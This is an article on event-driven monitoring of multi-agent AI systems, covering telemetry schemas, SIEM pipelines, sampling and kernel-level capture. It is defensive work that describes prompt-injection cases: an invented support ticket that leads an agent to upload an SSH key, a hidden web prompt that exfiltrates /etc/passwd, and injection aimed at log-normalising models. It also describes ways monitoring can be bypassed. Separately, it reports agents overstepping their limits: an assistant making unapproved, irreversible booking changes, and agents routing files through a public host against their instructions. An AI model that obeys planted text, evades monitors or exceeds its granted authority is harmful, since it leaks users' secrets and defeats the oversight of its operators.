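# Event-driven observability for multi-agent AI systems: event streams, anomaly detection and security information systems

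## Agents, logs and conventional security monitoring

Event-driven observability for multi-agent AI systems means recording what AI agents do as they do it, so that people and software can check the behaviour and reconstruct it later. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions over several steps and carries them out through tools. A multi-agent system contains several agents that delegate work, exchange messages or share resources such as files and databases. Each step can produce an event, a time-stamped record, with named fields, of one thing that happened. Security teams now feed streams of these events into systems originally built to monitor computers and human users. Those systems look for known attacks and unusual behaviour, and much of the difficulty arises because unusual behaviour and unsafe behaviour are different.

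### Agents, tools and delegation

Definitions of an agent differ mainly in length. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals-intelligence and cyber security agency, describes an agentic system as a language model combined with external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows. People set the goals, constraints and permissions, and the system then pursues the goal over time, sometimes creating subtasks or subagents (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) defines agents more briefly as language models that autonomously use tools in a loop. On each turn of the loop, the model produces either an answer or a tool call, which is a request to run a function outside the model, such as reading a file or calling a web service. Ordinary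 software runs the function and adds the result to the text the model reads, and the loop begins again.

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface that Anthropic introduced in 2024. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's development kits, which is a better measure of programmers' interest than of the number of running agents.

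The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* gives an example of a tool call. The AI application first requests a list of tools from each connected server (a program that offers tools). Each server returns its tools' names, descriptions and expected inputs, and the application merges the lists into one registry for the model. The model then selects a weather tool, with San Francisco as the location and imperial units. The application sends the tool's name and those arguments to the server, which runs the function and returns a line of text giving 68°F and partly cloudy skies. The call is the important step for security because it turns generated text into an action. The protocol's specification for tools recommends that a person always be able to deny a call and that applications log tool use for audit, but an application can omit both and still conform.

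Delegation adds a layer that coordinates the agents. When a user asks Anthropic's research system a question, a lead agent plans the work and starts three to five subagents at once. Each subagent searches separately and returns its findings, and the lead agent may then start more. Early versions sometimes launched 50 subagents for a simple query. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency calls this coordinating layer the orchestration layer and allows for tasks that run in sequence, in parallel or only under certain conditions.

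Agents often pass each other very little information. In Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems*, an order-lookup agent reads a full order history and gives the main agent a summary of 50 to 100 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). This keeps the main agent's context short, but the main agent's records then contain only the summary. An investigator who wants to know what the summary left out also needs the lookup agent's records.

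### Logs, metrics, spans and traces

Telemetry is the data a running system emits about itself, and instrumentation is the code or probes that produce it. Much of the current vocabulary comes from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that publishes shared telemetry formats and software. MCP's maintainers have deprecated the protocol's own logging feature and now direct developers to OpenTelemetry or the standard error stream.

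OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer* defines a log as a time-stamped message from a component, and a metric as a number aggregated over a period, such as an error rate. A span records one operation, with its start, its end and a pointer to the operation that caused it. A trace is the set of spans that belong to one task, joined by a shared identifier. If a user asks a research agent for the directors of forty companies, the top span covers the whole request. The lead agent's planning and each subagent have their own spans below it, and each subagent's searches have spans below that subagent's span. An operator could learn from a metric that searches had doubled since noon, but would need the trace to see which subagent was searching and which request had set it off. A log line on its own usually lacks that context.

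Monitoring means watching for conditions that someone chose in advance, such as an error rate above two per cent or five failed logins in a minute. Observability means being able to reconstruct what happened from the records, including things that nobody thought to watch for. According to OpenTelemetry, an application is properly instrumented when developers can troubleshoot a problem without adding more instrumentation. An agent that overwrites the wrong table may not trigger any monitor, but if the system is observable, people can use the records to find out which instruction led to the overwrite.

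An analyst's software can receive records through event-driven collection or periodic polling. In event-driven collection, the system emits a record whenever something happens. In periodic polling, a collector checks the system's state at intervals and misses anything that begins and ends between checks. MCP supports both. An application can subscribe to notices that a server's list of tools has changed, or it can keep a copy of the list and request it again when the copy expires (after five minutes in the worked example). If a tool is added and removed within those five minutes, a subscribed application should receive two notices, but one that relies on its copy would miss the tool.

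### The security pipeline

Conventional security monitoring processes records in a fixed series of stages. Most organisations run the middle stages on a SIEM (security information and event management) system, which collects events from many sources, correlates them and raises alerts. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) is a detailed guide to running one. A simple example illustrates the stages. Someone steals an employee's password, logs in at night and copies a customer database to an outside address.

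The first stage consists of sensors, which are anything that writes a record. Here, they are the login server, the database and the firewall. Any gap at this stage carries through to the later ones. In the Directorate's example, an organisation forwards logs from only ten of its twelve directory servers, so activity on the other two is missing from the SIEM.

Normalisation then converts the records to one format. One product may label an address "src_ip" and another "sourceAddress", and timestamps from different time zones need aligning before analysts can put events in order. For storage, the Directorate prefers that logs go first to a separate repository, from which the SIEM draws, because processing can damage the originals and intruders delete logs to hide their activity. As a starting point, it suggests keeping administrative and security events for at least a year and informational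 logs for 90 days.

The theft becomes visible at the correlation stage. A night login, a large database read and a large upload are each unremarkable alone, but a rule can detect all three occurring under one account within an hour. The SIEM runs such queries on a schedule or on demand, so even a record that arrives immediately may wait for the next run. When a rule matches, the SIEM raises an alert, which means that something should be examined but is not yet a finding.

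Human triage comes last. Staff in a security operations centre (SOC), the team that examines alerts and responds to them, decide which alerts deserve attention, pull the related records and often simply ask the employee. The Directorate recommends that security teams have the authority to question users about their behaviour.

Endpoint detection and response (EDR) products monitor files, processes and network connections on a machine. They send records to the SIEM and can also block a program immediately. User and entity behaviour analytics (UEBA) products score people, accounts and machines against their own past behaviour, so a night login counts for more if the employee has never worked at night.

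Collecting more data does not necessarily improve monitoring. Most SIEM vendors charge by log volume, and in the Directorate's experience teams more often collect too much than too little. They then struggle to write effective rules, and analysts facing many false alarms miss real ones or respond to them late.

### Misuse detection and anomaly detection

The correlation stage can use two methods, misuse detection and anomaly detection. Training texts such as InformIT's *Intrusion Detection Overview* call these signature-based and profile-based detection. Misuse detection matches events against known bad patterns, such as the sequence of commands in a published attack. It gives an analyst a specific reason for each alert, but it only works if someone has already described the attack. Anomaly detection flags departures from a baseline, which is a model of past behaviour. It can flag an attack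 that nobody has described, but the analyst learns from the alert only that something improbable happened.

Anomaly detection as a general method goes back to Dorothy Denning's 1987 paper *An Intrusion-Detection Model*. Her model uses audit records that list a subject (normally a user), an action, the object of the action, any error, the resources used and the time. It builds a statistical profile of each subject's habits and compares new activity with that profile. One of her tests calculates the mean and standard deviation of a measure and flags any value more than *d* standard deviations from the mean. If an account opens 20 files an hour on average, with a standard deviation of 5, then *d* = 4 gives an accepted range of 0 to 40, and an hour with 60 files counts as an anomaly. Chebyshev's inequality guarantees that at most 1/*d*² of all values, here one in sixteen, fall outside the range,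 whatever their distribution, as long as the account's habits stay the same.

Denning explicitly assumed that exploiting a system's weaknesses involves abnormal use of the system, so abnormal patterns of use can reveal security violations. This is plausible for a thief with a stolen password, who works at different hours and looks for different things than the account's owner. It holds less well for an employee who leaks documents she opens every day, because her behavior barely departs from her profile. An employee who changes departments no longer fits his profile, even though he is doing no harm.

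Building a baseline also takes work. The Directorate expects a team to spend at least several weeks collecting logs and investigating oddities before it has a good sense of normal activity. If an intruder is already inside during those weeks, the intruder's activity becomes part of the baseline. Once the baseline is out of date, a query may return no result because the detector no longer fits the network, and the team may wrongly conclude that nothing is amiss.

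### Measuring a detector's errors

A detector can be wrong by flagging a harmless case (a false positive) or by passing over an unsafe one (a false negative). Unsafe behaviour here means behaviour that causes or risks harm, or exceeds the authority the agent was given. Suppose a detector examines 1,000 completed agent tasks, of which 100 were unsafe, with these invented results:

| | Unsafe tasks | Harmless tasks | Total |
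|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 45 | 125 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of unsafe cases that the detector flags, here 80 of 100, or 80 per cent. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, here 45 of 900, or 5 per cent. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are unsafe, here 80 of 125, or 64 per cent. People easily confuse the last two. This detector's false positive rate is only 5 per cent, but 36 per cent of its alerts are false, and that share grows as unsafe tasks become rarer.

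False-positive rates also need to be compared in the same unit, such as events or tasks. If a detector wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless events, each task consists of 50 events and the errors are independent, about 40 per cent of harmless tasks will set off at least one alert (1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.395). That is far more than with a detector that wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless tasks.

### How agents differ from older software

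Older software mostly accepts inputs of a fixed form. An agent's input is text that the system assembles as it runs, from instructions, earlier conversation, tool results and retrieved web pages or emails, and any of these can contain text written by an attacker. In an example from Microsoft, an email agent asks a research agent to look something up on the web. The research agent fetches a page with hidden instructions in it and passes the content back as trusted input, and the email agent then forwards sensitive documents to outsiders. No component fails, so error rates and response times look normal.

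In such a case, the evidence of what went wrong is in the wording of a web page. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 90 studies, describes agent logs as semi-structured because the instrumentation fixes the hierarchy and metadata, while questions, retrieved text and model messages remain largely free text. Normalisation can reconcile two names for an address field, but it is much less useful for a paragraph of prose in which one sentence is an attack.

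Agents also take varying paths through the same task. Anthropic's engineers found that runs differ even with identical prompts, and that one agent might search three sources where another searches ten, both validly. An unfamiliar sequence of calls is therefore weaker evidence of a problem in an agent than in a program with fixed code paths, and a baseline loose enough to accept all the valid paths will also accept some bad ones. The engineers also found that small changes to the lead agent can unpredictably alter the subagents' behaviour, so editing one prompt can make a baseline out of date.

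Finally, agents use accounts, keys and access rights that a person or an organisation has lent them. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) warned in July that combining autonomy with tool access and operational privileges can lead to privilege escalation and data compromise, and that interactions among several agents make oversight even harder. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) also recounted an ABC News report of a small case that followed within weeks, in which an AI assistant made unapproved changes in a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list without its user's explicit approval, and it could not reverse the removal.

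A booking system that records only the account name would show changes like these as the customer's own. Wang and colleagues therefore include permission information among their ten criteria for comparing methods of logging agents. To meet this criterion, a record must include the permission that determined whether the agent was allowed to act, even if the record already identifies the agent.

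## What an agent event record contains

An event record's usefulness depends on which fields developers fill in. OpenTelemetry has tried to define a shared set of fields for AI systems through its semantic conventions for generative AI. Each convention gives a field, which OpenTelemetry calls an attribute, one name and one meaning, so that software from different makers can read the same record.

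### OpenTelemetry's conventions for AI systems

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* covers events, metrics, and spans for model calls and agent operations. It also lists additions for MCP and for providers such as Anthropic and OpenAI. The main metrics are token use and operation duration, according to OpenObserve, a maker of monitoring software. Events can hold the model's input and output text.

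Each span records the name of its operation. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines `create_agent` for setting up an agent, usually on a remote service, and `invoke_agent` for running one. Running a tool is recorded as `execute_tool`, and model calls have their own operation names, such as `chat`.

Spans for both agent operations must record the operation's name and the model's provider. They must also record the agent's identifier, name, description and version if the application has them. An `invoke_agent` span must include the conversation's identifier if the application has one. It should also record the number of input and output tokens, settings such as temperature, the reason the model stopped, and the model that replied, which can differ from the one requested. Version 1.41 of the conventions requires the name of an `execute_tool` span to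 include the tool's name, according to a version-by-version list of changes from the database company Greptime (2026).

Some of these attributes are weaker evidence than their names suggest. The instrumentation infers the provider's name and may record OpenAI for a model that another company runs, because many services accept requests in OpenAI's format. The agent's description is free text from the application, such as "Helps with math problems". No attribute on a `create_agent` span lists the files, accounts or tools the agent may use.

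Instrumentation leaves out message content unless an operator opts in. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* applies this rule to system instructions, messages sent to the model and messages the model returns, and warns that the messages are likely to contain personal data. Definitions of the available tools are also opt-in, because they can be very large. If an operator turns content on, the record holds the messages in the order the model received them, including the name, arguments and result of each tool call, although the instrumentation may filter or shorten them.

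This default makes faults harder to investigate. OpenObserve points out that engineers can usually fix a slow database query without reading the rows, but they usually need the prompt and the response to explain a bad answer from a language model. An investigator looking for a hidden instruction, as in Microsoft's example, also needs them.

### Whether the conventions are stable

Secondary sources disagree about whether the conventions are stable. Shah (2026) reported on 22 June, in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Semantic Conventions*, that OpenTelemetry's working group had stabilised them that month. The project's own pages do not support this. OpenTelemetry's site notice, *Moved*, directs readers to a separate repository and states that the old page is no longer maintained. The text from before the move lists every attribute specific to generative AI as "Development", and in it the project promises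 a new transition plan before it declares any of them stable.

The June edition of Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026), a newsletter from a monitoring company that contributes to the project, describes the same event as a move. Version 1.42.0 of the general conventions deprecated the AI definitions and left stubs pointing to a new repository, where the working group can publish without waiting for the general release cycle. Boyu Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026) found that the new repository was still in development and had no official release as of 21 August. The newsletter's monthly summaries up to October mention no later stabilisation, but each is only a few lines long. Shah's article also relies on an attribute, `gen_ai.system`, that version 1.37 had already replaced with `gen_ai.provider.name`. The conventions therefore moved in June 2026 and, according to the latest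 direct evidence, were still in development in August.

OpenTelemetry tells makers of instrumentation written for version 1.36 or earlier not to change what it emits by default; users have to set an environment variable to get the newer attributes. Two agents in one company can therefore record the provider under different names. A detection rule that looks for `gen_ai.provider.name` will find nothing in the older agent's records and will not report an error. Other makers have published competing conventions, such as OpenInference and OpenLLMetry, which solve the same problems with incompatible attribute names, according to the abstract of a session at Open Source Summit Europe (2026).

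### A ticket summary as a stream of events

The following invented example uses the operation names from the conventions. A user asks for a summary of support ticket 4812. An orchestrator, the agent that plans and assigns work, delegates the task to a reader agent. The reader fetches the ticket, reads an SSH key (a file that lets its holder log in to servers without a password) and makes a web request.

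| Event | Time | Agent | Operation | Parent | Content, if recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | 10:02:00 | Orchestrator | `invoke_agent` | none | User: "Summarise ticket 4812" |
| E2 | 10:02:01 | Orchestrator | `chat` | E1 | The model asks for the reader agent |
| E3 | 10:02:03 | Reader | `invoke_agent` | E1 | "Read ticket 4812 and return a summary" |
| E4 | 10:02:05 | Reader | `execute_tool`: get_ticket | E3 | Argument: 4812. Result: the ticket's text |
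| E5 | 10:02:07 | Reader | `chat` | E3 | The model reads the ticket and asks for a file |
| E6 | 10:02:09 | Reader | `execute_tool`: read_file | E3 | Argument: ~/.ssh/id_ed25519. Result: the key |
| E7 | 10:02:11 | Reader | `execute_tool`: http_request | E3 | POST to status.example.net, with the key in the body |
| E8 | 10:02:14 | Reader | `chat` | E3 | The model writes a correct summary |

The table leaves out the reader's other model calls and the orchestrator's final answer. The ticket describes a failed deployment, but the outsider who filed it added a line telling the reader to post the key to an outside address "for verification". The reader posts the key and also writes the summary, and the user notices nothing.

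If the operator leaves out messages, tool arguments and tool results, the record of the reader's work contains only a ticket fetch, a file read and a web request, all successful and within ten seconds. A harmless run could leave the same three tool names if the reader opened a log file mentioned in the ticket and then looked up an error code on the web. Only the path in E6 and the address and body in E7 distinguish the theft from the lookup. An investigator also needs the text of the ticket in E4 to find out why the reader opened the key.

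### Reasoning and permissions

Even a record with full content can lack the reader's grounds for opening the key and its authority to do so, both of which an investigator would want here. A November 2026 survey by Wang and colleagues examined how often researchers' logging methods keep such information. It groups its ten criteria by where, what and how a method logs.

The "where" criteria concern scope, which may be whole runs, individual calls to models and tools, or communication between agents. In the ticket example, logging whole runs would link E1 through E8, logging individual calls would capture E6 on its own, and logging communication would capture the handover at E3. The "what" criteria cover context about the agents and their state, inputs and results, reasoning, permissions, and runtime data such as time and token use. The "how" criteria distinguish code inside the agent's software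 from interception at an outside boundary such as a gateway, which affects how far an analyst can trust the record.

Wang and colleagues compared 16 logging studies and found that the methods commonly record inputs, results, runtime data and context, but record reasoning and permissions less consistently. Their discussion names two studies whose methods keep explicit reasoning and three whose methods keep authorisation information. They attribute the gap to how easily software can observe each kind of information. A wrapper around a tool can copy the arguments and the result, but it cannot copy a plan that the agent never wrote down or an access rule that another system holds. Wang and colleagues also found that the methods record local activity more thoroughly than interactions between agents.

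The criterion for reasoning is strict, since a prompt and a response alone do not meet it. The survey also excluded industrial documentation and papers that only introduce tools, so its finding describes research prototypes, and companies may log more or less.

Recording the reader's permissions in E6 would quickly resolve part of the ticket case. If the reader had access only to the ticket system, the file read exceeded its authority, whatever the ticket contained. If someone had given the reader access to the whole home directory, that grant was partly at fault.

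Reasoning is harder to use because it is only the model's own account of its choice. At E5, the model might have written that the ticket required it to verify credentials, which would still help an investigator find the planted line. When reasoning is missing from the record, software can reconstruct candidate reasoning from the agent's inputs and outputs, as Watson, one of the systems in the survey, does. The result is an inference about the agent, not part of the original record.

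### The July 2026 Internet-Draft

*AgentOps Observability for Failure Detection and Attribution* (Pei, 2026) proposes an event format for finding failures in agent systems and tracing them to their cause. Every event must carry nine fields: a schema version, an event identifier, a session identifier, a timestamp, a sequence number, the actor, the phase of the task, the event type and a status. The actor can be an agent, a tool, a person or the environment, among others.

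Pei's format would record the ticket differently from OpenTelemetry's spans. A span for E6 is complete only once the tool has returned the key. Pei's format records a tool call and its result as separate events, so a detector could receive the path before the result arrives. It also has a separate record for delegation, with the delegating agent, the receiving agent, a pointer to the instruction and an optional pointer to any constraints.

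Each piece of evidence can also carry a label that gives its origin as observed, self-reported or derived. A file read that the tool server logged is observed. If the agent that read the file explained that it was verifying credentials, that explanation would be self-reported, and software must not treat it as an authoritative account of what happened inside the model. Pei gives a security reason for keeping the two apart: an agent or tool may try to hide a failure or frame another actor.

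The document is an Internet-Draft, a working document circulated in the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. It is intended for the standards track but is not a standard. Pei is the sole author of this first version, which expires on 22 January 2027 unless a new version replaces it. Under its own terms, Internet-Drafts are suitable for citation only as "work in progress". Pei does not claim that any implementations have exchanged records in the format.

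### Converting records to a common schema

Because several conventions are in use, a security team that monitors agents from different makers has to normalise their records before it can write one rule for all of them. The simplest method is a fixed list of translations. In May 2026, Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026) reported that the OpenTelemetry Collector, a program that receives, processes and forwards telemetry, had gained a component for normalising AI telemetry. It maps OpenInference's names, which begin with `llm.`, to OpenTelemetry's, which begin with `gen_ai.`. A contributor to the Dynatrace Community forum tried the component on an application that used OpenLLMetry and could not find the old names he expected, because newer versions of that library already write many of OpenTelemetry's names. The right translation therefore depends on the version of each library as well as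 its maker.

Researchers' tools mostly work the same way. Wang and colleagues describe two of them, AgentPex and VCC. AgentPex uses a separate adapter for each format. VCC treats a trace as a compiler treats source code, parsing it into typed elements and then producing different views from them. Both tools need new code for each new format.

Security teams also have their own common schemas, such as the open-source Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF). OCSF sorts security events into classes, such as file activity, web requests and logins, and defines the attributes of each class. A converter could turn E6 into a file-activity event and E7 into a web-request event, and a SIEM could then run its existing rules for stolen keys on them. The converter would also need to carry over the agent's name, the conversation and the parent span. Without these, the SIEM would record only a file read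 by the account the reader runs under, and an analyst could not trace it back to the ticket.

Two records can have the same field names and still differ in meaning. Under OpenTelemetry's conventions, the input token count should include tokens that the provider served from a cache. If 50 of a request's 100 input tokens came from the cache, instrumentation that follows this rule records 100, but instrumentation that copies only the provider's count of uncached tokens records 50 in the same field. When a company switches from the second kind to the first, the agent's recorded token use doubles, and a detector with a baseline built on the old counts will report an anomaly even though the agent's behavior has not changed.

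A similar problem affects actions. One tool might report success when a web server replies, even if the reply is a refusal, while another reports success only if the server accepted the data. After normalisation, both results appear as "ok" in the status field, so an analyst who reads "ok" at E7 cannot tell from that word alone whether the key was accepted. Wang and colleagues concluded that existing methods have standardised structure more than meaning, because each mapping still depends on the conventions of its source.

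A language model can do some of the mapping. FOAP, a system by Billiris and Gill that Wang and colleagues review, accepts telemetry without requiring a schema in advance. A language model helps to convert each record to a standard event while the agents are still running, and FOAP keeps the original record alongside the event. FOAP therefore handles changing formats better than a fixed list, since nobody has to write an adapter before an unfamiliar record arrives. But in the prototype's evaluation, normalisation succeeded less often as events became more varied, and processing slowed down with more concurrent and more complex events. The drop in success is a significant weakness because variety is the reason for using a model.

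If the model wrongly converts E6 into an ordinary document read, an analyst can still find the path in the original record, which FOAP keeps. The normalising model also reads text that an attacker may have written. Pei warns that an agent or tool can inject instructions into a model that diagnoses failures, and a model that normalises records is vulnerable in the same way. An attacker could plant a second line in ticket 4812 instructing any software that reads the log to classify the next file read as routine.

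### Volume and private data

Recording content makes the stream much larger, mainly because an application typically resends the earlier conversation to the model at every turn. If each turn adds *k* tokens and every model call records its full input, *n* turns produce *k* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 recorded tokens. With 50 turns of 1,000 tokens each, the log holds 1,275,000 tokens, although the conversation itself contains only 50,000. An earlier version of the conventions wrote a separate event for each message. Greptime reports that these events flooded long conversations and were hard to search and link, and version 1.37 changed how records hold the chat history. A team that pays its SIEM vendor by volume may be able to afford full content only in cheaper storage outside the SIEM.

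Metrics are far smaller, but OpenTelemetry's software caps the number of distinct combinations of attribute values that one metric can hold. Beyond the cap, the total stays correct, but the software combines the excess measurements into a single data point and drops all their attributes (Datadog, *OpenTelemetry News*, August 2026). For example, if a developer counts tool calls by success or failure and then adds the conversation's identifier as an attribute, the identifiers soon exhaust the cap. From then on, even the breakdown into successes and failures is unreliable.

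The main argument against recording content is that it can expose private data. Agent records can contain prompts, personal details, credentials, source code and retrieved documents. In the ticket example, the result of E6 is the key. An operator who has turned on content capture has a good record of the theft, but also has a second copy of the key in a log store that many engineers may be able to search.

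Under Pei's draft, producers would either redact such fields or replace them with a reference containing a hash (a short fingerprint computed from the content), the content type, a location with restricted access and a sensitivity label. An investigator with permission can then retrieve the original, while everyone else can still check whether two records refer to the same content. But a hash does not conceal content that is easy to guess. Anyone who has the hash of a four-digit code can compute the hashes of all 10,000 possible codes and find the match, so Pei rules out treating hashing alone as anonymisation.

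Redaction can also fail without anyone noticing. Datadog's August edition describes a bug in the Collector's redaction component, which applied its patterns in an order that could change between runs. When two patterns matched overlapping parts of a value, the component masked different parts on different runs, and some values may have stayed readable. The maintainers have fixed the order, but operators who ran the earlier versions may still have unmasked values in storage.

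### Sampling

Operators reduce volume further by sampling, which means keeping some traces and discarding the rest. Head sampling makes this choice for each trace when the trace begins. For model calls and agent creation, OpenTelemetry lists five attributes that instrumentation should supply at the start of a span because a sampler may need them: the operation, the provider, the requested model, and the server's address and port. In the ticket example, these would be the same as for any other summary by the same agents, so a head sampler could not use them to pick out the trace with the theft.

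With tail sampling, the decision to keep or discard a trace is made once the trace is complete. In a configuration that Datadog describes, the Collector gathers all the spans of a trace in one place and keeps traces with errors, long delays or other chosen features, plus a random share of the rest. It calculates request rates, errors and durations before it discards anything, so these statistics stay accurate for all traffic while the volume of exported traces falls by about 98 per cent.

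This sampling works well for engineers checking whether a service is fast and reliable, because they already have the overall figures and need only a random sample of ordinary requests as examples. A security investigator may need one particular trace. The ticket task finishes in a few seconds without an error, so its trace is among those sampled at random. If the sampler keeps 2 per cent of such traces, the record of the theft has a 2 per cent chance of surviving. If the same planted line works in ten separate tasks, the chance that at least one trace survives is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 per cent. The chance reaches 95 per cent only after 149 successful thefts, and the statistics on speed and errors could look normal throughout.

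An operator can make the sampler more likely to keep relevant traces by adding a condition, such as keeping every trace in which a tool reads from the .ssh directory. The sampler needs the file's path to apply this condition, but the path is missing if the operator has left out tool arguments. Like misuse detection, such a condition covers only what someone has described in advance. An anomaly detector might notice something else, but it has to process the stream before the sampler discards most of it.

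Pei therefore considers head sampling alone generally insufficient for failed tasks and recommends delaying the sampling decision so that anomalies, rule violations or failures can trigger it. Whenever software keeps any event from a session, it should also keep the task boundaries, delegations, rule violations, anomaly candidates and recovery attempts. In the ticket task, this would preserve the handover at E3 even if storage limits meant dropping the message text. The recommendation does not help if no trigger flags a session and the sampler discards it entirely.

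## Where events are captured and how far they can be trusted

A sampler can only keep events that some software has already captured. That software can run inside the agent framework (the library that runs the agent's loop), at a gateway between the agent and its tools, or in the operating system. Its position determines which events it can capture and which component writes the record, which affects how far an investigator can trust that record.

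### Inside the agent framework

Frameworks capture events through callbacks and wrappers. A callback is a function that the framework runs when a particular event occurs, such as the start of a tool call. A wrapper is code around another function that copies the function's arguments and result. AgentTrace, which Wang and colleagues review, finds the public methods in an agent's Python code and wraps them.

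In the ticket example, framework capture can produce all eight events and the links between them, because the framework starts the reader, calls the model and runs the tools. Framework capture depends on developers to instrument every path and update the instrumentation whenever the framework changes.

The framework also doesn't record what happens outside its own code. If the planted line had told the reader to run a script that read the key and posted it, the framework would have recorded one successful command. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) describes nearly the same case, in which a helper script uploads the contents of the .ssh directory. The smallest unit in an agent's own log is a single action, so the script leaves one entry, without the files it read or the hosts it contacted.

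### At a gateway

An MCP gateway is a single endpoint through which an agent reaches many tool servers. *GatewayBench* (2026) compares seven gateways, including AgentCore from Amazon Web Services. One reason to add a gateway is that MCP has no audit trail by default. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, lists this as a separate threat.

In *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, Mishra and Sharad (2026) built a gateway that writes one event for each tool call. Every event includes the time, the user, the agent, the tool, a delegation identifier and one of a few standard verbs, such as "read" or "share". Optional fields give the type of resource and whether data left the organisation. The gateway does not need to inspect content, so it could record E6 as "read, credential" without storing the key.

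The gateway fills in some fields itself, such as the authenticated user and the tool's address. Labels from the agent, such as its task description, are only untrusted hints. If a call arrives without a delegation, the gateway records the delegation as "unknown" instead of omitting the field.

To measure the overhead, Mishra and Sharad ran three workflows 50 times each with real tool calls, producing about 70,000 events. The extra fields added 247 bytes to an event of 341 bytes, and the gateway's processing took at most 0.29 milliseconds longer in 95 per cent of calls. They warn that both the test and the overhead were small and that the overhead would be higher in production. The timing covers attaching the delegation and writing the event, but not the network delay that a separate gateway server might add.

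A gateway can capture only the calls that pass through it. If the reader's file and web functions are part of its own program, only the ticket fetch (E4) reaches the gateway, which then records no sign of the theft. Mishra and Sharad acknowledge that a bypass produces no direct signal. Agents can also leave the approved route without an attacker's help. Bühler and colleagues recount a case, disclosed by OpenAI, in which agents building a spreadsheet together were told to use only local files. When a fault prevented them from reading each other's files, they passed the spreadsheet through a public file-hosting service.

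### In the operating system

A program must go through the operating system's kernel to open a file, start another program or connect to a network. On Linux, eBPF lets an operator run small programs at chosen points inside the kernel, after the kernel has checked that they are safe. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses eBPF to observe an agent without changing its code.

AgentSight captures two streams. The first is the agent's conversation with its model. AgentSight attaches probes to the encryption library's write and read functions, so it captures outgoing text before encryption and incoming text after decryption. The second stream consists of system events, such as new processes, opened files and network connections. A filter in the kernel discards events from any process that the agent or its descendants did not start.

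The software then has to work out which model reply led to which system event. It uses three clues: whether the process descends from the agent, whether the event came within 100 to 500 milliseconds of the reply, and whether the reply contains the same filename, address or command. In the ticket example, the model's reply at E5 names the key file and the reader's process opens that file moments later, so all three clues should agree. Finally, a second language model reads the matched events and judges whether they look suspicious.

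Zheng and colleagues measured AgentSight's overhead by running Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on three tasks, each three times with AgentSight and three times without. With AgentSight, exploring a code repository took 3.4 per cent longer, writing code 4.9 per cent and compiling 0.4 per cent, an average of 2.9 per cent. These figures are rough because an agent can take a different number of steps each time.

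The AgentSight paper reports three case studies. In the first, a project's instructions sent a coding agent to a web page with a hidden prompt, and the agent then sent the system's password file (/etc/passwd) to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and a second model gave the trace a high attack score. In the second, AgentSight revealed that an agent was repeating the same failed search. In the third, it showed that six coding agents were waiting for files locked by one another. These cases show that the method can work, but the paper reports no recall or false positive rate, and neither can be measured from a single attack.

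The following table shows what each capture point would record in the ticket example, assuming that both agents run in one program on one machine, the ticket tool is behind a gateway, and the file and web tools are part of the reader's program.

| Event | Framework | Gateway | Operating system |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1: user's request | Yes | No | Only as text in the model traffic |
| E2, E5, E8: model calls | Yes | No | Yes, with probes on the encryption library |
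| E3: handover to the reader | Yes | No | Only as text in the model traffic |
| E4: ticket fetch | Yes | Yes | The connection, and the content if a probe covers it |
| E6: key read | Yes | No | The path and the process |
| E7: upload | Yes | No | The network address, and the body if a probe covers it |
| The same theft by a script | One command | No | The path and the network address |

Of the three, only operating-system capture would record the script's file read and upload. It works only if the operator puts probes on the right encryption library and the right machine. If the file tool ran on a remote server, probes on the reader's machine would record a connection to that server but not that the file was opened. Zheng and colleagues call the boundaries they observe tamper-proof, but none of their tests involved an agent that tried to evade the probes. An agent with administrator rights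 could try to remove them.

### AgentLoupe: carrying the cause in the kernel

Timing and process ancestry both fail when an agent prepares an action for later. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an attacker who persuades an agent to install a scheduled job. An hour later, the system's scheduler runs the job, which opens a connection that lets the attacker control the machine. The scheduler is not a descendant of the agent, and the delay is far longer than half a second.

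AgentLoupe attaches a number to each new prompt when its probes capture the text. The kernel-side software then passes the number along as the agent acts:

1. A process that handles the prompt receives the number, and any process it starts inherits it.
2. When a numbered process writes a file, AgentLoupe associates the number with that file.
3. When another process later opens or runs the file, that process receives the number.
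4. Network connections pass the number on in a similar way.

In the example, the number passes from the prompt to the scheduled job's files, then to the process that contacts the attacker. AgentLoupe keeps the numbers in tables inside the kernel, so the operator does not have to modify the kernel itself.

Numbers could spread too widely, because many unrelated processes may open the same file. Bao and colleagues limit this by starting a new number with each independent prompt and recording only a link to the old one. They describe the resulting associations as definitive, but a number only shows that a process touched a file, not that the file's contents caused what the process did next.

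The overhead test again used Claude Code on three tasks, with five runs per configuration. AgentLoupe slowed exploring a repository by 4.5 per cent, writing code by 8.0 per cent and compiling by 7.7 per cent. AgentSight slowed the same tasks by 4.5, 2.5 and 1.7 per cent on the same machine. Most of AgentLoupe's slowdown on the writing and compiling tasks came from passing the numbers along. With that switched off, compiling was slightly faster than with no monitoring, so differences of a fraction of a per cent are probably noise.

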